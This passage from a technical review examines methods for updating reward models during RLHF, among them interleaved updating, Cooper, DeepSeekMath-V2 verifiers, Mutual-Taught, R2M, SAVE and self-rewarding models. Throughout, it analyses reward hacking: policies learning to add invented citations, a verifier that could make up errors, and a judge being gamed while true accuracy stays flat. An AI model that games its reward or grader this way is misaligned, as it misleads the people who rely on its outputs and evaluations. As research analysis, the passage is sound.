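Asghari and colleagues report that periodic updating works better with shorter periods, but shorter periods require more training when both models restart at every refit. With 200,000 labels, their period of 400 batches already requires about eight rounds of training, and refitting after every batch would require more than 3,000. Interleaved updating avoids these restarts by continuing from the current reward model and policy.

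Both start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT. A cycle of training then goes as follows:

1. As described earlier, the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, the simulator compares two of each sixteen, and the reward model takes one step on the 64 labels. The policy samples each word from the five likeliest.
2. The updated reward model scores all sixteen responses. The policy takes a step using the labeled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
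3. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model scores them. This time there are no labels. The policy takes another step, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the second-highest and second-lowest.

The policy therefore learns from up to 512 responses per cycle, while the simulator judges only 128. This may help explain why the reward model was useful. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF, their name for training with a fixed reward model, but fell well short of the interleaved version.

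### The affirmative nudge

Interleaved updating never restarts the policy. That approach failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but there the policy took 6,000 steps in each round before the reward model received any new labels. Correcting the reward model after every batch gives its errors less time to harm the policy. Some risk remains, because Asghari and colleagues found that earlier interleaved methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse.

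Their solution was a small change to the policy update. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $p$ be the probability, according to the reward model, that a labeler would choose $y$. The update for $y$ is

$$\Big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes $y$ more likely. The reinforcement signal multiplies this gradient and determines how strongly the update moves the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the signal is negative. The second part is a KL penalty, which the procedure computes for each word of the response.

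In the ice example, the reward model gave response A a 73% chance of beating response B. Without $\epsilon$, A's signal would be 0.73 − 0.5 = +0.23. The policy also trains on the pair in reverse order, which gives B a signal of 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23, so the two signals add up to zero. If we set $\epsilon = 0.02$ for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.21, which slightly pushes the policy toward the responses it has just written. Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Using probabilities instead of raw scores also limits how much an absurdly high score for an invented citation can affect one update, because $p - 1/2$ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

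With the nudge, the late fall in performance did not occur. The researchers also tried going back to a policy from before the fall, and lowering the learning rate to delay it, but both gave worse results. They present the nudge as a practical fix and do not explain in detail why it works.

One possible explanation is how the policy samples its responses. It samples only from the five most likely words at each step, so slightly reinforcing all of its responses moves probability away from less likely words. Without this reinforcement, pushing down the losing responses might move some probability toward those words, which would never be sampled and so never scored. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, raising the probabilities of all responses equally would have no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to one. The experiments do not test this explanation.

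### A KL penalty with a moving reference

Instead of staying frozen at the SFT model, the reference $\bar\pi$ in this KL penalty follows the policy. The researchers call it an anchor. Its parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the policy's parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With $\eta = 0.99$ (again an invented value), the anchor moves 1% of the way toward the policy after each step. If the policy kept moving at a constant rate in one direction, the anchor would stay about 99 steps behind. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move.

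A moving anchor makes more sense when the reward model keeps learning, since the policy's new responses soon receive labels. With a fixed reward model, a moving anchor lets the policy drift away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Asghari and colleagues used the moving anchor in all their procedures, including offline RLHF. They protected the offline policy by saving a copy every 160 batches and keeping the one with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts.

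### Choosing which responses to compare

The basic interleaved procedure randomly chooses two of the sixteen responses for the simulator to compare. The full method looks for the pair whose label would be most informative. The same group had already studied this idea with a fixed policy in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), and found that a reward model needed far fewer labels when its uncertainty guided the choice of comparisons.

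Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each network adds its own correction to the main reward score, so each makes its own prediction about every pair. The correction has a fixed random part and a part trained on the labels. The networks' predictions should converge where there are plenty of relevant labels, but the random parts keep them apart where there are few. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the total number of parameters because all its members share the same large underlying network.

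Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, the procedure calculates how much the predicted probability $p$ varies across the ensemble, and it sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator. Suppose the ensemble has only four members, and the policy has written two more responses to the ice prompt. A2 rewords A, and C gives A's explanation but opens with an invented citation.

| Pair | Each member's probability that A wins | Average | Variance |
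|---|---|---|---|
| A and A2 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| A and B | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00005 |
| A and C | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.095 |

The procedure would choose A and C. On average, the members also give A a 50% chance against A2, but they agree that it is a toss-up, so a label would teach the reward model almost nothing. They disagree about C, and a label would show which of them are wrong. In a similar example from Asghari and colleagues' own model, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

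As with reward hacking, an ensemble misses errors that all its members share, and this may happen more often here because the members share most of their parameters. If they all scored invented citations much higher, the variance for A and C would be low, and the simulator would probably never compare them. Choosing two of the sixteen responses at random would at least give C a one-in-eight chance of being compared.

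### What produced the tenfold gain

The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers measured performance as the win rate against the original SFT model on 1,000 held-out prompts. They say earlier work on choosing informative comparisons reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

That tenfold gain combines the effects of several changes. The four procedures differ as follows:

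| Procedure | Source of the labeled responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | SFT model | Random | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | Random | Both restart every 25,600 labels |
| Interleaved | Current policy | Random | Both continue after every 64 labels |
| Interleaved with informative pairs | Current policy | Highest variance in the ensemble | Both continue after every 64 labels |

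Asghari and colleagues show the separate results only as curves. They describe all three alternatives as much better than offline RLHF and single out the version with informative pairs for its large improvement. Updating the reward model and choosing informative pairs therefore both seem to have helped, but the tenfold figure applies only to the two combined.

The periodic procedure is the best test of whether fresh responses help, because it is otherwise almost identical to offline RLHF. It can't show any benefit at 20,000 labels, however, because it is the same as offline RLHF for the first 25,600 labels, which all come from the SFT model's responses.

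The interleaved procedure also trains its policy differently from offline RLHF. Its policy gets the affirmative nudge, extra unlabeled prompts, and training on the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the offline policy trains on random pairs without the nudge. Some of the gap may therefore come from better policy training rather than a better reward model. A cleaner experiment would train the offline policy the same way and keep only its reward model fixed.

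The value of choosing informative pairs is easier to isolate, because the two interleaved procedures can be compared. The one that chooses informative pairs also has a larger output network in its reward model, but the researchers found that this network did not improve the other procedures.

### Simulated labels and a long extrapolation

The simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so the policy's win rate would go up if it learned to exploit one of the simulator's errors. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues have the same limitation. The results show that a policy can learn one judge's preferences from far fewer labels, but not that people would prefer the resulting responses by the same margin.

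The simulator is also easier to learn from than people. It turns scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula the reward model assumes. Its scoring standards stay the same throughout the run, and it provides labels immediately, whereas with human labelers the policy would have to wait after every batch. Choosing informative pairs could also work less well with people. If the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees are also hard for people to judge, their labels may be inconsistent, and the procedure would keep requesting labels for such pairs.

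Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They get this by fitting a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how fast it then approaches 100%. The projected gain, found by setting the two methods' win rates equal, depends heavily on the ratio of their values of $b$. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the new method's $b$ must be about 2.2 times offline RLHF's. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. A gain of 1,000 at a million labels means that offline RLHF would need a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiments used (200,000 training prompts with one label each). The curve also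 assumes that the win rate can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

Other researchers will have trouble checking these results. Asghari and colleagues say that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce them, and their prompts come from an internal collection.

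## Can the reward model be updated without new human labels?

A reward model learns from preference pairs, but people don't have to label them. Developers have taken labels from answer keys, repeated checks by a language model, and the order in which the policy wrote its responses. These substitutes cost far less than human labels, and some are cheap enough to use at every training step.

Training signals that don't require new human labels differ in what they can add to a reward model. An answer key adds information about quality, because it can show that a high-scoring solution is wrong. Other signals mostly adapt the reward model to the policy's new outputs, using labels derived from the reward model's own scores. This can still help when, for example, a reward model trained on few bulleted lists scores them erratically, since more examples could make its scores steadier. But if it overrates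 responses with invented citations, labels based on its scores will repeat the mistake.

### Answer keys

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) corrects the reward model using math problems with known answers. It starts with Math-Verify, a program that computes a verifiable reward by comparing final answers. The program is reliable when it accepts a response but not when it rejects one. On labeled solutions from the VerifyBench benchmark, it accepted 360 responses, of which 345 (96%) were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses because it cannot parse answers written in unusual forms.

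A reward model can assess answers more flexibly than a rule-based checker such as Math-Verify. VerifyRM, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives the problem, the known answer and the response. Its training set contained 58,700 responses that Math-Verify and a language model judge had labeled the same way. VerifyRM judged 89.4% of the VerifyBench math responses correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

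Cooper then updates VerifyRM alongside the policy. Each training step has two stages:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. VerifyRM takes a step on one preference pair per problem. The positive example is a randomly chosen response that Math-Verify accepted. To make the negative example, a language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks the result. If this produces no valid pair, the reward model skips the problem.

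On VerifyBench, 204 of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct. Using the policy's rejected responses as negative examples would be simpler, but about 28% of the negative labels would have been wrong.

Rewriting may also help against reward hacking. Suppose the policy starts opening its solutions with "I have double-checked this answer", and VerifyRM rewards the phrase. A rewritten solution will probably keep the phrase, so both examples contain it, and VerifyRM has to distinguish them by their answers. This would not work for a trick that appears only in wrong responses, because neither example would include it.

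Hong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 problems and tested them on GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Math Odyssey, which range from elementary to competition math. With a fixed VerifyRM, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while its MATH500 accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52%. Its accuracy in the final results is far lower. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

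| Reward used in training | MATH500 accuracy, Qwen | MATH500 accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Math-Verify | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 34.88% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% over the five benchmarks for the Qwen policy trained with the fixed VerifyRM, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. By either average, the policy was much worse than the original model.

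This is strong evidence that updating a reward model can prevent a collapse, because both runs started with the same VerifyRM. The fixed model also received the known answer with every response, so its failure came from no longer using that answer properly on the policy's new responses. VerifyBench accuracy did not reveal this failure, because the benchmark's responses come from other models and do not include the policy's exploits. The updated model scored about 89.7% throughout the run, almost the same as the fixed one.

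The case for Cooper over Math-Verify alone is much weaker. Cooper's advantage with Qwen averaged 0.54 percentage points across the five benchmarks. When the researchers rounded its rewards to 0 or 1, like Math-Verify's, its MATH500 accuracy was 57.15%, slightly below Math-Verify's. Cooper needs a known answer for every problem, and a developer who has those answers can avoid the collapse by using Math-Verify as the reward. Math-Verify rejects some correct answers, but this seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because the policy learned to write its answers in a form the program could read.

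### Checking a proof many times

A proof has no final answer to check, and even when a problem does have one, a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) therefore uses a language model as the reward model. This verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

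The project began with human labels, which were mathematicians' scores for an initial set of proofs. The researchers trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to match these scores. If $s$ is the mathematician's score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$. For example, if the verifier gives 0.5 to a proof that the mathematician scored 0, its reward is 0.5.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by correctly guessing that a proof is bad and making up an error to justify its score. To prevent this, the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the errors in an analysis are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate.

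Training alternates between the verifier and a proof generator, which is the policy. In each iteration, the researchers improve the verifier, make a copy of it to start the generator, and train the generator with GRPO, mainly on the verifier's scores. As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier may miss them in a single reading. Its next round of training needs correct labels for these harder proofs, which the researchers produce as follows:

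1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The researchers take the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If none of the $n$ analyses found a confirmed problem, the proof receives a 1. They discard any other proof or send it to a mathematician.

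In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

Extra checking can produce a better label than the verifier would give in one attempt. If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing a particular gap each time it reads a proof, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 readings finds the gap is $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. The meta-verifier then only has to check whether the reported gap is real, which is easier than finding it. Training on the resulting label should make the verifier more likely to notice similar gaps in a single reading.

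The new information comes from extra computation and is limited to errors that the verifier can sometimes detect. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, reading a proof 64 times is no better than reading it once, and the procedure may label the flawed proof as perfect. Similarly, repeated reading could expose an invented citation that a model sometimes flags as fake, but not one that it could identify only by searching a library.

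The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's judgment. However, the proofs came from a very large search, which began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The results show that the complete system works well, but no comparison run kept the verifier fixed after the first iteration, so it is unknown how much the later updates contributed.

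### Assuming that newer responses are better

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key and no proof to check. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues get their labels from the order in which the policy wrote its responses. They start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and an existing reward model of the same size. They divide about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset into three parts, one for each of these steps:

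1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
2. The old and new versions of the policy each respond to a fresh set of prompts. The researchers label the new version's response as the better one and retrain the reward model on these pairs, along with some pairs that the original reward model labeled.
3. The updated reward model ranks the new policy's responses, and DPO trains the policy again.

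The second step assumes that a policy trained to get higher scores now writes better responses. This is reasonable as long as the scores still track quality, and it can provide information that the reward model's individual scores lack. Each score contains some random error, but the policy learns from thousands of rankings, so many of those errors should average out. If the reward model scores a new response slightly below the old one by mistake, labeling the new one as better can correct it.

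The experiments give this idea some support. When Shi and colleagues retrained the reward model using only its own earlier rankings, the policy's AlpacaEval score was 6.3 points lower than with the mixture of labels. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the reward model makes consistently, because the policy learns that error too.

The ice example shows how this can go wrong. Before the first step, the policy generates the correct response A, which scores 1.2. The reward model overrates invented citations, so DPO trains the policy to add them. The new policy generates response C, which adds an invented citation to A and scores 2.0. Because C is newer, the procedure labels it as better than A.

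To filter out doubtful pairs, the researchers discard any pair in which the existing reward model scores the new response below the old one by at least one standard deviation of the old policy's scores. C scores 0.8 higher than A, so that pair stays in the training set. The reward model already gives C a $\sigma(0.8) \approx 69\%$ chance of beating A, and training on the label pushes that probability higher. The next policy update then rewards invented citations even more.

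Now suppose the old policy had written C, and the new one had stopped inventing citations and written A. The label would be correct, but A scores 0.8 lower than C. The filter would therefore discard this pair, even though it would correct the error reinforced by the pair the filter kept.

The assumption also failed in a longer run. Shi and colleagues divided the policy's training prompts into four smaller sets and updated the policy four times. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and 44.9%, then fell to 40.3%. Yet the reward model preferred the fourth policy's responses to the third's 57.7% of the time. The researchers' rule is to stop training if this figure falls below 60%, which would have caught the decline. The rule would not catch an exploit that the reward model strongly prefers, because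 the figure would be high.

In the main experiment, Mutual-Taught reached a 54.1% win rate after two policy updates, while iterative DPO with the original reward model reached 47.2% after three. Updating the reward model cannot explain the whole gap, because Mutual-Taught already led 38.4% to 33.6% after the first update, when both methods had used only the original reward model. Mutual-Taught also selects the best checkpoint from each update and used a slightly higher learning rate, and either difference might explain the early lead.

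For a cleaner test, Mutual-Taught trained another policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with one round of DPO, changing only the reward model. The policy's win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update, and 46.8% after two. GPT-4 was the judge, so the higher win rates show that the updated reward models agreed better with GPT-4's preferences, without any new labels from GPT-4 or from people. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, almost all the improvement was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The chat and safety scores barely changed.

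### Using agreement between responses

An earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy, also made preference pairs from the policy's own responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then retrained the reward model once, on both human preferences and the synthetic pairs, and used it to train a new policy from the SFT model.

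To make the synthetic pairs, the method samples ten responses to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group holds at least half of the responses, the method labels a response from that group as better than one from outside it. Agreement provides information that a single response does not if the policy gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. If the policy usually makes the same mistake, the method labels responses with that mistake as better. The method is also of little use for creative requests, because good responses may all have different meanings.

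The labels matched those of a simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the reward model simply ranked two responses. Human raters preferred the final policy's responses to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 57.4% of prompts, compared with 55.1% for a PPO policy trained with the original reward model. Both of these win rates have a standard error of about 1.8 points, given 805 prompts, and the PPO figure came from an earlier study, so the difference is weak evidence that retraining helped.

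### The policy's hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or word fragment. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that the policy's hidden states carry some information about preferences. In the deeper layers, the hidden states of preferred responses were more similar to each other than to those of rejected responses. Their method, R2M, gives the policy's hidden states to the reward model.

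In an ordinary reward model, the last layer, or reward head, computes the score from a single vector, $H$. R2M adds an attention layer that uses $H$ to pick out relevant parts of the policy's hidden states and combines them into a second vector, $\hat H$. The reward head then scores a mixture:

$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat H + \omega H$$

The weight $\omega$ starts near 1 and falls during the run, so the policy's hidden states gradually gain influence.

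After each policy step, R2M updates only the reward model's attention layer and reward head, so the updates take little compute. For each prompt, it uses the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a preference pair. A second term in the loss spreads the scores further apart as the policy's responses lose variety.

R2M's labels come from the reward model's own scores, so any new information about quality has to come from the hidden states. A policy's hidden states may differ when it writes an invented citation rather than a real one. But if the reward model gives the response with the invented citation the highest score, training on these labels pushes the reward head to reward whatever hidden states accompany that response.

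Huang and colleagues compared R2M with a fixed reward model, using an algorithm similar to GRPO called RLOO. They also tested a version that updates the reward head in the same way but does not use hidden states:

| Policy and test | Fixed reward model | Reward head updated | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
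| Pythia-2.8B, summaries of Reddit posts | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Updating the reward head alone helped on chat but did considerable harm on summaries, so training a reward model on its own rankings is risky. The hidden states seem to have helped. With random noise in their place, Llama's win rate was 25.4%, below the result with the fixed reward model. During the Llama run, the reward model's agreement with UltraFeedback's held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. A gain that large would be surprising if R2M had only reinforced the reward model's existing scores.

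### Comparing each response with an average

*The Flip Side of RLHF*, which presents the SAVE method, shows why pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses can mislead a reward model. One of its prompts asks for the topic of a passage about early color films. The policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which the reward model scored at 7.47 and 7.72. Both answers are correct, but labeling the second as better teaches the reward model to prefer its wording.

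SAVE instead compares each response with an anchor, the average score that the reward model predicts for responses to that prompt. The anchor for the film question was 5.375, so SAVE counted both answers as good. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the update generally raises scores above the anchor and lowers scores below it. A filter removes responses that score too close to the anchor. The minimum difference starts at about 1.1 and falls to zero by halfway through the run.

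For the responses above the anchor, the loss is

$$L_+ = -\frac{1}{|G_+|}\sum_{y\in G_+}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in G_+}e^{R(y')}}$$

where $G_+$ is the set of those responses, $|G_+|$ is their number, $R(y)$ is a response's score, and $V$ is the anchor. This formula has a useful side effect. Suppose that a quarter of the way through the run, most responses to the ice question are poor and the anchor is 0.5. Responses A and C score 1.2 and 2.0, so both are in $G_+$. C's fraction in the formula is about 0.60 and A's is about 0.27. The loss pulls both fractions toward one half, which lowers C's score and raises A's. The reward model's preference for the invented citation becomes slightly weaker.

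The effect reverses once invented citations become common. If half of the policy's responses resemble A and half resemble C, the average score is 1.6. Once the anchor reaches that average, A is below it and C is above it, so the update lowers A's score and raises C's. The direction of the update still depends on how often the policy uses the exploit, not on any evidence about whether the citation is real.

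The researchers also defend SAVE on theoretical grounds. They argue that the policy's responses make good training examples because policy training exploits the reward model's errors. Their proof assumes that the reward model's loss rises as such errors become more common. That assumption is doubtful for invented citations, because the loss depends only on the reward model's own scores and anchor, and can stay low when the model scores a bad response far above the anchor.

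In the better of two experiments, which used Qwen3-4B as the policy, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Pairing the highest and lowest scores gave 76.1%, and further training on existing preference data gave 76.4%. When SAVE updated the reward model but the policy stayed frozen, accuracy was 76.5%, so most of the gain depended on having a policy that kept changing. With the older Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, SAVE reached only 76.7%. The gains are small but probably useful, since they also carried over to policy training:

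| Reward model used to train Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| Original reward model, fixed | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| R2M | 52.0% | 32.6% |
| SAVE, updated during the run | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| Reward model improved by SAVE, then fixed | 54.2% | 33.9% |

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses on both benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that human ratings would be stronger evidence. R2M's advantage over a fixed reward model on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.3 points here, far less than in its original experiments, though those used different models and a different judging setup.

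Mutual-Taught's best policy came from a new run in which the improved reward model stayed fixed. The reward model also kept its advantage when the researchers used it, unchanged, to train Mistral. In both cases, at least part of the benefit came from starting with a better reward model, which does not need to be updated while the new policy trains.

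## How does a self-rewarding language model work, and does it become a better judge?

Mutual-Taught, R2M and SAVE all train a reward model alongside a separate policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one model to both answer prompts and judge the answers. The researchers hoped that each round of training would improve both skills, and that better judging would make the labels for the next round more accurate.

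### Seed data from people

The procedure starts with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written responses that people have ranked. The first set, used to train the model to answer, contains 3,200 prompts, each with a top-ranked response.

The second set teaches the model to judge. Each of its 1,630 examples contains a prompt, a response and the grading instruction, followed by a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has human rankings but no justifications or scores, so the researchers asked a model trained on the first set to write them. They kept its evaluations only when the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking.

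Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produces the iteration 1 model, which has not yet learned anything from its own grades.

### One round of self-reward

Each round after that has five steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B writes new prompts. It sees eight examples each time, six from the seed data and two that a model wrote earlier. A filter removes prompts that are too similar to existing ones.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
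3. The policy grades each response three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs. The resulting model is both the policy and the judge in the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The judge stays the same within a round, because the policy grades all the responses before DPO begins. The method resembles periodic updating in this respect.

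In the main experiment, Llama 2-Chat, a separate model that stayed fixed throughout, wrote the training prompts. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the self-rewarding models could write them. All three iterations wrote usable prompts in 30 out of 30 attempts, although the later two often went on to answer them.

Another outside model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and asked Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the previous one on 253 validation prompts. Its preferences influenced which version of the policy they kept each round, though it did not label any training pairs.

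### From four scores to a preference pair

Under the grading instruction, a response can earn up to five points, one at a time. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering the basics usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organized answer from the perspective of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for an expertly tailored answer with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving its score.

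The instruction's wording matters a great deal. A model trained only on the first seed set ranked pairs of responses in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with this instruction, but 26.6% of the time with another five-point instruction that described each score as a separate category.

Suppose that the policy writes the four responses to the ice question from earlier sections and gives them these invented grades:

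| Response | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: water expands as it freezes | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| A2: the same explanation, reworded | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C: A's explanation after an invented citation | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| B: cold things rise | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

A has the highest average and B the lowest, so the preference pair is A over B. DPO then makes A more likely relative to B. The procedure does not use A2 or C. If A and A2 had tied for first, either could have been paired with B. If all four responses had averaged 4.00, the prompt would have produced no preference pair to train on.

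Ties became a serious problem when Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples. The model sometimes ignored the required format, and when it followed the format, it usually gave a score of 4. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting policies were much weaker.

None of the five points explicitly requires the response to be true. If the model took C's invented citation as a sign of expertise and gave C scores of 5, 5 and 4, C would average 4.67 and the preference pair would become C over B. DPO would then reinforce the invented citation along with the correct explanation, and the judge in the next round would be a model that had just learned to write such citations.

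The losing response is important. When the researchers instead fine-tuned only on 11,254 responses that the model had given a perfect score, the policy did no better than the baseline.

### Three iterations of Llama 2 70B

| Measure | Iteration 1 (seed data only) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
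| Responses with a perfect score that people ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with the full ranking correct | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The third iteration had a higher win rate than Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That was impressive for a model that began with a few thousand seed examples, but the comparison is now dated because the models are from 2023.

Part of the improvement may come from longer answers. The third iteration's AlpacaEval responses were on average 2.3 times as long as the first's, and the win rates in the table are not adjusted for length. GPT-4 was also the only judge on that benchmark. The researchers compared responses to 50 prompts blind, with three people rating each pair, and again found a growing advantage over a model trained only on the first seed set. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect only GPT-4's preferences, but people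 can also favour longer answers, and 50 prompts is a small sample.

Win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Accuracy on the GSM8K math test fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third iterations. The researchers tested only two rounds of self-reward with one base model, and they expect the improvement to level off eventually.

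The judge seems to have improved slightly through self-reward, but most of its skill came from people. Adding the judging examples to the seed data raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-reward added another three points. The test set had 541 responses to about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so three points is about fifteen pairs.

The judge improved even though the self-reward rounds contained almost nothing that looked like a grading task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following grading instructions. However, people wrote the responses in this test, so it cannot show whether the judge also got better at grading the policy's own responses, which were becoming much longer.

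### The argument for superhuman feedback

Yuan and colleagues argue that training an AI system to outperform people will require better feedback than people can give, so their aim goes beyond reducing labeling costs. A reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human judgment, and if it stays frozen, it cannot improve along with the policy. A model that judges its own work can keep improving as a judge.

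The first part of this argument is plausible for tasks where people can't reliably recognize the better answer. The second part applies only within a single run, because developers can refit a frozen reward model between runs, as Anthropic and Meta did. In the abstract of their paper's conference version, Yuan and colleagues instead make the more careful claim that reward models need additional human preference data to improve.

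The experiment showed only that a model well below GPT-4's level could improve for two rounds using its own grades, as judged by GPT-4 and the researchers. It included no task on which the model judged better than a person. Measuring agreement with human rankings could not detect superhuman judgment, because a judge that noticed an error people had missed would score lower for disagreeing with them.

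The researchers also do not report a run in which the iteration 1 judge labeled both rounds, so their results don't show how much of the third iteration's gain came from the updated judge. The judge that labeled the second round agreed with people only 1.7 points more often than the iteration 1 judge, so another round of training on new prompts could explain most of the gain.

They left open whether a policy could learn to exploit its own grading. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, later found a clear case of this on GSM8K, where a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. The theoretical guarantee in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) does not settle the question either, because the reward in its training procedure is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response, rather than a score the model gives after reading a grading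 instruction.

### Meta-Rewarding

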